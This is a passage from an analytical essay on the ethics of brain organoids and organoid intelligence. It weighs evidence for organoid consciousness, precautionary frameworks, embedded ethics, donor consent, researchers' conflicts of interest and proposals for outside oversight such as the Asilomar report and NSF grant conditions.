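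Balcı's group has the stronger argument. Authors may define a word as they like, but many people see a title without ever seeing the definition, and to most of them "sentience" suggests feeling. Hartung's own article repeated the phrase without the definition. The criticism doesn't undermine the experiment, however, because the evidence that feedback changed the cells' behaviour doesn't depend on what that behaviour is called. Hartung and colleagues report that Kagan and his co-authors have since called for standard terminology and for ways to measure morally relevant properties such as consciousness.

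Some of the harshest critics of calling organoids intelligent still take the ethics seriously. Sergiu Pașca told The New York Times (2025) that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous", but he also said it was important to discuss the ethics of organoids, and he hosted a meeting on the subject in California that month.

### Does it matter that people make organoids for a purpose?

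Hartung and colleagues argue that an organoid's origin is relevant to its moral standing, because scientists engineer organoids from stem cells for human ends, whereas an embryo develops naturally. They add that the possible medical benefits provide a "strong utilitarian rationale", and that duties to patients may justify creating organoids with limited capabilities.

The second argument is about whether researchers may use organoids, not whether organoids are sentient or have moral status. A large enough benefit might justify harming something that has moral status, as defenders of animal research believe, but it would not show that the harm doesn't matter.

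There are better reasons to think origin matters. Many people value an embryo partly for what it could become, and an organoid in a dish has no prospect of becoming a person. Origin may also be evidence about feeling. Pain helps animals avoid injury, which would explain why it evolved, but an organoid has no body to protect and no ancestors that survived because they felt pain. And if scientists decide what to build, they can leave out structures they suspect could support suffering.

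But a maker's purpose doesn't change what its creation can feel. Parents sometimes conceive a child partly so that it can donate cells to a sick sibling, and nobody thinks the child matters less. A pig bred for meat feels pain just as a wild boar does. If anything, people who deliberately create a being that can suffer have more responsibility for it than for one they came across. The evolutionary argument is also less reassuring than it looks, because organoids grow from human cells and develop whatever human genes can build without a body's guidance.

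An organoid's origin can therefore affect how likely it is to have feelings and whether it could become a person, but if it does suffer, its interests still count. Hartung and colleagues' emphasis on functional capacities supports the same conclusion.

### How good are the reasons for doubt?

Wood and colleagues set out the sceptics' case before arguing against it. Organoids have no symmetrical cortex with distinct lobes, no cerebellum and no hippocampus, and most lack blood vessels and the brain's immune cells. They receive no sensory input and cannot act on anything. Some philosophers add that consciousness belongs to the whole organism, so it is a mistake to attribute it to a piece of brain. Germany's National Academy of Sciences has concluded that organoids will not become conscious in the foreseeable future.

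Wood and colleagues reply that engineers are already removing many of these limits. They also think that most theories of consciousness allow for the possibility that organoids could be conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a unified whole, a quantity called Φ. A system doesn't need many neurons or any contact with the outside world to be conscious, and dreaming shows how experience can continue with little input. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across widespread networks. Wood and colleagues see early signs of such broadcasting in organoids' coordinated activity. They acknowledge one exception, the temporal theory, under which consciousness requires input from a body and its surroundings.

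Their reading of the workspace theory is generous. In that theory, a broadcast makes a particular piece of information available to many specialised processes, but a burst of firing can sweep through an organoid without carrying any such information. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, list modular and hierarchical organisation among the features of networks that can learn, and acknowledge that engineered cultures do not fully replicate it. Organoids are more likely to count as conscious under integrated information theory, but so are many other simple systems, so the theory does little to single organoids out.

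Wood and colleagues argue more broadly that heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough, so sceptics need a principle that explains why brain organoids would develop other brain functions but never consciousness. This shifts the burden of proof too far, because heart cells beat individually, while consciousness may depend on large-scale wiring that cells in a dish never form. Their argument does show that it is easier to defend the claim that brain organoids are not yet conscious than the claim that they never will be.

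Wood and colleagues limit their argument to organoids that contain several brain regions or that researchers have fused together, and think that single-region organoids may lack the necessary integration. For OI, Smirnova and colleagues want to connect organoids to sensors and eventually to each other. If they succeed, sceptics will no longer be able to say that the tissue is cut off from the world, and may find it harder to say that it lacks integration. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told The New York Times that he worries that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of the human brain. The Braille experiment does not come close to this, because only software combined its three organoids' responses.

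### Looking for signs of feeling

Doctors usually judge whether people are conscious by what they say and do, but an organoid can't speak. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) finds that most existing tests are of limited use, and many of the groups that most need a test have none.

J. Lomax Boyd, another co-author of the OI paper, and N. Lipshitz propose to look at behaviour. As Hartung and colleagues summarise their 2024 article, moral status rests on four features, and consciousness matters morally if it makes them possible:

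- an evaluative stance, roughly the capacity to find things good or bad
- self-directedness, or a concern with oneself
- agency, the ability to act on one's own aims
- other-directedness, or a concern with others.

Boyd and Lipshitz warn against inferring morally relevant consciousness from anatomy alone, and want researchers to adapt methods from the study of animal minds. One such method tests for trade-offs. Hermit crabs that receive an electric shock are more likely to abandon their shell if it is a type they like less, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell rather than reacting only by reflex.

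No organoid has done anything comparable. In the pole-balancing experiment, researchers chose the goal and software selected the training. The Pong cultures changed their activity after receiving unpredictable stimulation for each miss. The theory behind the experiment explains this change without any feeling, though it might look like avoiding something unpleasant. Today's organoids therefore give no evidence of the four features. Researchers could run a real trade-off test on a larger, trained organoid with several possible actions, so OI might make the question easier to study. But an organoid can only do what its electrodes allow, so one with no outputs would fail every behavioural test even if it could feel.

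Measures of brain activity avoid that problem. The best known is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013 and which researchers use with brain-injured patients who can't communicate. They apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. Software marks each place as active or inactive at each moment, then compresses this grid of ones and zeros much as a computer compresses a file:

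PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here L is the number of entries in the grid, c is the number of distinct patterns the compression finds, and H corrects for the proportion of ones. A response that stays local or is the same everywhere compresses easily and scores low, while one that is both widespread and varied scores high. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states in all 150 people in their reference group.

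Organoids that respond to a pulse with one burst across the whole network, as in the recent study of repeated stimulation, would probably score low on the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Larger organoids with more varied wiring could score higher, but their scores would be hard to interpret because the threshold of 0.31 comes from people who could report whether they had been conscious, which organoids can't do. Smirnova and colleagues object that proposals to use the PCI assume subjective experience where simple responsiveness could explain the behaviour. They are right that complexity doesn't prove experience, but a high score would still be a reason to look more closely.

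The latest proposal is an experimental framework for testing organoids for consciousness, published in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026 by Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* ("How to test whether brain organoids have consciousness") that Melloni does not think organoids are conscious now, but considers it conceivable in future because the technology is developing so quickly. She wants scientists to work out the tests beforehand. For OI, that would mean having a test ready before anyone trains much larger organoids.

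### Precaution while the question is open

Hartung and colleagues mention a version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a potentially harmful action. This standard would be very strict for organoids, because nobody can currently prove that a piece of living brain tissue feels nothing.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. He argues that society should then take precautions in proportion to those risks, without waiting for certainty. If the evidence falls short of this but is still worrying, he calls the thing an "investigation priority" that scientists should study urgently. Birch puts present organoids in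 this second group, but he would consider an organoid a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking.

This rule gives researchers something definite to watch for, which the Baltimore Declaration did not. Making cortex-like tissue a hundred times larger would not by itself trigger precautions, but fusing it with a functioning brainstem organoid would. The rule relies on theories that give the brainstem a central role in feeling. If the cortex alone can support experience, the rule could fail to cover the organoids that OI researchers want to build.

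Precaution can also do harm, including to animals. Hartung and colleagues note that ethicists have to weigh concerns about organoids against the welfare of the animals they could replace. If strict rules slowed toxicity tests on small organoids, laboratories might continue to test chemicals on rats and rabbits, which almost certainly feel pain. That is a good reason not to restrict today's organoids over a remote possibility of sentience. The argument is much weaker for large organoids trained as computers, because the alternative to those is usually a silicon chip.

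## What is "embedded ethics", and is it enough?

In embedded ethics, ethicists join a research team and examine issues as the work proceeds. Ethics committees usually assess a research plan only before an experiment starts. Smirnova and colleagues want an ethics team to follow OI research from the beginning and feed its analysis back into the research. They expect ethical views to change as scientists learn more about organoids, so a single review at the start would soon be out of date.

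The method can catch problems early, but it leaves decisions with the laboratory. Hartung and his co-authors have since called for outside review as well.

### What the ethicists would examine

The OI paper includes a preliminary framework of ethical issues, which draws on the 2022 workshop. Morales Pantoja and colleagues list the questions that came out of the workshop's ethics sessions:

- Could brain organoids become conscious or sentient, and what is consciousness?
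- Could they feel pain and suffer, and if so, at what stage of development?
- Must researchers tell a donor if they discover something relevant to the donor's health?
- Do donors keep any rights after the donation, for instance over uses that the consent form didn't mention?
- What are the technical, ethical and legal boundaries of OI?

Smirnova and colleagues also raise privacy and intellectual property. An organoid carries its donor's genome, so data about the tissue can also be data about the donor. The questions about donors already apply to the organoids that laboratories grow today, whether or not those organoids can feel anything.

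### Bringing in the public

Smirnova and colleagues point out a gap in their own method. Ethicists can study which features would give an organoid moral status, but joining a laboratory doesn't tell them what the public values. Many people may care less about what an organoid can feel than about what it means to be human. Proof that the cells feel nothing will not reassure someone who thinks a computer made of human brain cells violates human dignity. Smirnova and colleagues cite research showing that policies to reduce harm often fail to win over people whose opposition rests on moral conviction.

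They therefore propose a three-way loop in which researchers describe a specific application, ethicists analyse it using theoretical principles, and members of the public with different moral outlooks evaluate it. The public's views then inform what the researchers and ethicists do next. The paper particularly calls for input from people whom OI could affect, such as neurodiversity advocates, who have a stake because it proposes using OI to study autism and to look for drugs that boost "underdeveloped cognitive functions". The paper's key points go further than its main text and include members of the public in the ethics teams.

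It is less clear how much the public could change. Smirnova and colleagues say they want OI to develop in a socially responsive way, but they also expect public engagement to prevent adverse reactions and maximise the field's impact. Better publicity could achieve those last two aims. The loop would need a way to change or end a project if people objected to it, and the paper says only that their views "inform" the work.

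Hartung and colleagues report that people surveyed generally support brain organoid research that aims to relieve disease, but worry about consciousness, human-animal mixtures and commercialisation. Most people know little about organoids, and media coverage easily sways them. Support for medical research is also weak evidence of support for biocomputing, which offers patients no direct benefit.

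### A worked case: news about a donor's health

Suppose a laboratory grows organoids from the skin cells of a volunteer recruited as a healthy control. The organoids keep firing in seizure-like bursts, and sequencing finds a gene variant associated with epilepsy. Should the laboratory tell the volunteer?

The researchers would first set out what they know. The variant might come from the volunteer or have arisen while the cells were growing in the laboratory. Bursts in a dish are weak evidence about a person, since organoids from the same donor can behave differently. The researchers may not know who the donor is, because many cell banks remove names before sending out cells.

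The ethicists would then ask whether the news would help. A warning might lead to earlier treatment, but a false alarm could cause needless fear. Some people would rather not know, and relatives who share the variant never agreed to any research. The ethicists might recommend telling donors only if a clinical test confirms the finding, the donor can act on it, and the donor has agreed to hear it.

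Members of the public would evaluate that rule. People with epilepsy might find it too strict, because they know how much an early warning can matter. Neurodiversity advocates might object if the laboratory applied it to variants associated with autism and described those variants as health problems. The laboratory could then rewrite its consent form to ask donors in advance what they want to be told, and ask the cell bank to keep a secure way of contacting them.

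That would help future donors, but the volunteer in this case signed the old form. Contacting them assumes they want to know, while staying silent could leave them at risk. If the researchers, ethicists and public disagree, somebody still has to decide, and the loop doesn't specify who.

### An ethicist at every meeting

In May 2026, Hartung told Spichak that an ethicist sits in on all of his laboratory's meetings so that they can discuss privacy or consciousness before problems arise. He also said that experiments are still "so far away" from anything that is "relevant material for ethicists", which, if true, makes it odd to have an ethicist at every meeting.

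The two statements are consistent if Hartung was thinking only of consciousness. An ethicist has little to assess in today's organoids, but one who joins early can help decide which signs of consciousness to look for and what the team should do if it sees them. As a general claim, though, the second statement is wrong, because consent, privacy and ownership become relevant as soon as someone donates cells. Hartung also runs the laboratory, and a director who thinks the ethical questions are remote may be slower to act on an ethicist's concerns.

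Besides having an ethicist attend meetings, the 2023 paper proposed that the ethicist's analysis should affect the research and that the public should have a say. Spichak's article gives no example of an experiment or consent form that changed because of the ethicist. Such an example would be better evidence for the method than attendance.

### Donor consent and ownership

Hartung and colleagues set out more detailed proposals in 2024. They want consent forms to explain the foreseeable uses of donated cells, including transplants into animals and assembloids, which are organoids joined together. Donors should be able to withdraw as new uses emerge, and researchers should ask for consent again before using cells in unforeseen ways. The forms should also cover ownership, commercial use and the privacy of genetic and medical data.

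One way to do this is dynamic consent, an online system that lets donors change their permissions over time, but Luo and Xie (2025), in *Cerebral organoids and organoid intelligence*, warn of "consent fatigue" and a digital divide between donors. If a donor withdraws, a laboratory can stop using their cells but can't retract what it has already published.

Hartung and colleagues also discuss an alternative called "consent for governance", from the bioethicists Sarah Boers, Johannes van Delden and Annelien Bredenoord. Under this model, donors agree to a system for deciding how others may use their cells, instead of approving each use. Its proponents worry that one-off consent helps to turn an organoid into an ordinary product and to put companies' interests ahead of the donor's. Consent for governance would be less work for donors than answering repeated requests, but how well it worked would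 depend on the body making the decisions.

Biocomputing makes broad consent harder to defend. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates discussed the problem at a conference in Asilomar, California. According to the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, some potential cell donors might object to "human-machine hybrids" or to using human neural tissue as a computer. Others might be upset by the fear that an organoid could keep their memories, though this is scientifically implausible. Participants did not agree on how specific consent should be, since a form that lists every possible use would burden donors and restrict research.

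Many laboratories use cell lines from people who gave broad consent years ago and may not know that their cells could become brain organoids. Henry Greely, the Stanford law professor, said in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent". He acknowledged that donors are not complaining in large numbers, but he worries that they could. According to Drug Target Review, a trade publication, another team wants project-specific forms that tell donors about the uncertainty over organoid consciousness. For OI, that seems a reasonable minimum. Donors don't need to understand every experiment, but most would want to know that researchers may try to build a computer from their cells.

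### Review and international standards

Hartung and colleagues also say that ordinary research ethics committees lack the expertise to judge every organoid experiment. They suggest adding neuroethicists and philosophers, taking a precautionary approach to higher-risk experiments, and possibly giving borderline cases the kind of oversight that applies to human embryo research.

Hartung and colleagues also want international agreement, perhaps through the World Health Organization or a United Nations bioethics committee. Rules differ between countries. The United States restricts federal funding for some research that mixes human and animal cells but has few other formal policies. Britain relies on its general rules for medical research and human tissue, while Germany is stricter about research that it considers contrary to human dignity. Hartung and colleagues list consent, data sharing and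 "restrictions on complex cognitive organoids" among the first subjects for agreement. By including the last item, they accept that outsiders might need to limit their own research, because the OI programme hopes to build complex organoids that learn.

Julian Kinderlerer, an expert in biotechnology law, had made a related case in his 2023 commentary, "Organoid Intelligence: Society Must Engage in the Ethics". As Hartung and colleagues summarise it, he calls for many different groups to be involved and considers human dignity and the rights of donors and organoids. The organoids' rights raise a practical problem for embedded ethics, because an organoid can't complain about bad treatment by a laboratory as a donor can. It would need someone to speak for it, and that person shouldn't depend on the laboratory. Kinderlerer's article was itself a companion piece from the policy arm of Frontiers,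 the OI paper's publisher.

### Independence and the power to stop

Critics of embedded ethics worry that ethicists inside a project will lose their independence. They may rely on the project for their salary, their access and a share of its publications. As they get to know the scientists, they may also come to see the work as the scientists do. Even an ethicist who stays critical may have no power beyond persuasion, so the scientists can ignore the advice and still point to the ethicist as proof that they take ethics seriously.

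Defenders of embedded ethics can reply that an independent committee sees only what researchers submit, usually after they have designed the experiment. Someone who attends laboratory meetings hears about ideas and unpublished results much earlier, when plans are still easy to change. The Asilomar Conference report supports part of this reply, noting that institutional committees work reactively, one proposal at a time. This supports having embedded ethicists but not relying on them alone, because although an insider may be the first to notice a problem, an outsider is better placed to insist that the laboratory stop.

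The interests declared in the 2023 paper make the worry more concrete. Five of its 21 authors have commercial ties:

| Author | Declared interest |
|---|---|
| Thomas Hartung | Royalties from the Johns Hopkins organoid patent that AxoSim licenses; consults for AxoSim |
| Lena Smirnova | Consults for AxoSim |
| Jens Schwamborn | Named inventor on a University of Luxembourg patent for midbrain organoids; co-founder and shareholder of OrganoTherapeutics, which licenses it |
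| Alysson Muotri | Co-founder of TISMOO, which works on genetic analysis and brain organoids; owns equity in it |
| Brett Kagan | Employee and shareholder of Cortical Labs; inventor on related patents |

J. Lomax Boyd and Jeffrey Kahn, the bioethicists among the authors, declare no such interests. Both work at Johns Hopkins, however, the university whose patent earns Hartung royalties. These ties are common in biomedical research and do not show that anyone's judgement is biased. But disclosing a conflict does not remove it. If an embedded ethicist recommended letting donors withdraw their cells from commercial products, for example, colleagues might lose money by agreeing.

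A laboratory could reduce the problem by having someone else pay the ethicist, and by guaranteeing the ethicist's right to publish disagreements and refer serious concerns to an outside body. For organoids, though, it isn't obvious which body that would be.

### Who oversees organoids from outside?

In the United States, institutional review boards protect human research subjects and animal care committees protect laboratory animals, but brain organoids are neither. "There's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids," Greely said in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025). Some universities have stem cell committees, but according to the Asilomar Conference report, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research require researchers only to report organoid work in a dish, not to have it reviewed, however complex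 the tissue.

Greely told Undark that twenty carefully chosen organoids, connected to each other, could be about the size of a mouse brain. He said researchers are allowed to cause a mouse pain only under regulation, but nobody has the job of regulating the organoids.

On 6 November 2025, the Harvard biologist Paola Arlotta and 16 others called for worldwide oversight of the field. The group included lawyers and philosophers, although the New York Times described them all as scientists. One member was the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who also works with Feng Guo, an engineer at Indiana University, on what might happen if Guo's organoid computers succeed. Smirnova and colleagues had named Hyun's earlier Brainstorm Project as the only comparable ethics effort they knew of. Hyun has experience of working alongside organoid engineers, and he evidently thinks the field needs outside oversight in addition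 to embedded ethics.

The Asilomar meeting followed from 10 to 12 November, and its report came out in September 2026. None of the OI paper's authors was on the list of attendees. One working group said that "we don't know how much neural organoid research is being done", because nobody keeps a central record. The report recommends a two-to-three-year process, run by a small team with money from several funders. The process would produce draft guidelines, a system for monitoring the field, material for the public and a design for a permanent organisation. It would also bring in more people from industry, patient groups and other parts of the world.

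These plans would improve on embedded ethics in one respect, because a body that watches the whole field could notice trends that no single laboratory would see. But that body might not have the power to stop a project. Most participants preferred "light touch" guidance to binding rules, and some thought the new body should recommend regulation only if guidance failed. Journals could refuse papers that lack an ethics review, and funders could make compliance a condition of grants, but the details have not been worked out. The report also acknowledges that funding could compromise an outside body's independence, and suggests that the money come from several sources.

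The proposed guidelines would cover donor consent, animal welfare, misuse, communication and medical treatments, but the report leaves the theoretical question of when an organoid might have morally relevant capacities to a parallel academic discussion, so that disagreement doesn't delay everything else. That is sensible for most organoid research, but it postpones the question that matters most for the large, trained organoids of OI.

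### Ethics as a condition of funding

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has already used one of the measures discussed at Asilomar. NSF's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI-2024/25)* invited proposals for biocomputing with organoids and required research on ethical, legal and social questions. Each team had to include ethics scholars as "active collaborators" who help shape the research throughout the project, and have social science expertise in its leadership. Teams also had to justify the project ethically, explain their choice of cell lines and set measurable goals for the ethics work.

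NSF refused to consider projects that used human embryonic stem cells or mixed human and non-human organisms. It allowed human iPSCs. Teams could also use plant cells or bacterial films, which would avoid most of the worries about human brain tissue.

This is a stronger version of embedded ethics than inviting ethicists to laboratory meetings, because teams could not get the money without a plan for the ethics work. The grants are substantial. NSF announced $14 million for seven projects in 2024, and Johns Hopkins won a four-year grant of about $2 million under the programme in August 2025, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of government grants. Even so, helping to shape a project does not necessarily give ethicists a veto over it.

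A funder's rules also apply only to those it funds. NSF accepted proposals only from American universities and non-profit organisations, so its conditions don't cover Cortical Labs and FinalSpark, companies that already sell access to living neurons, though Spichak reports that both also work with bioethicists.
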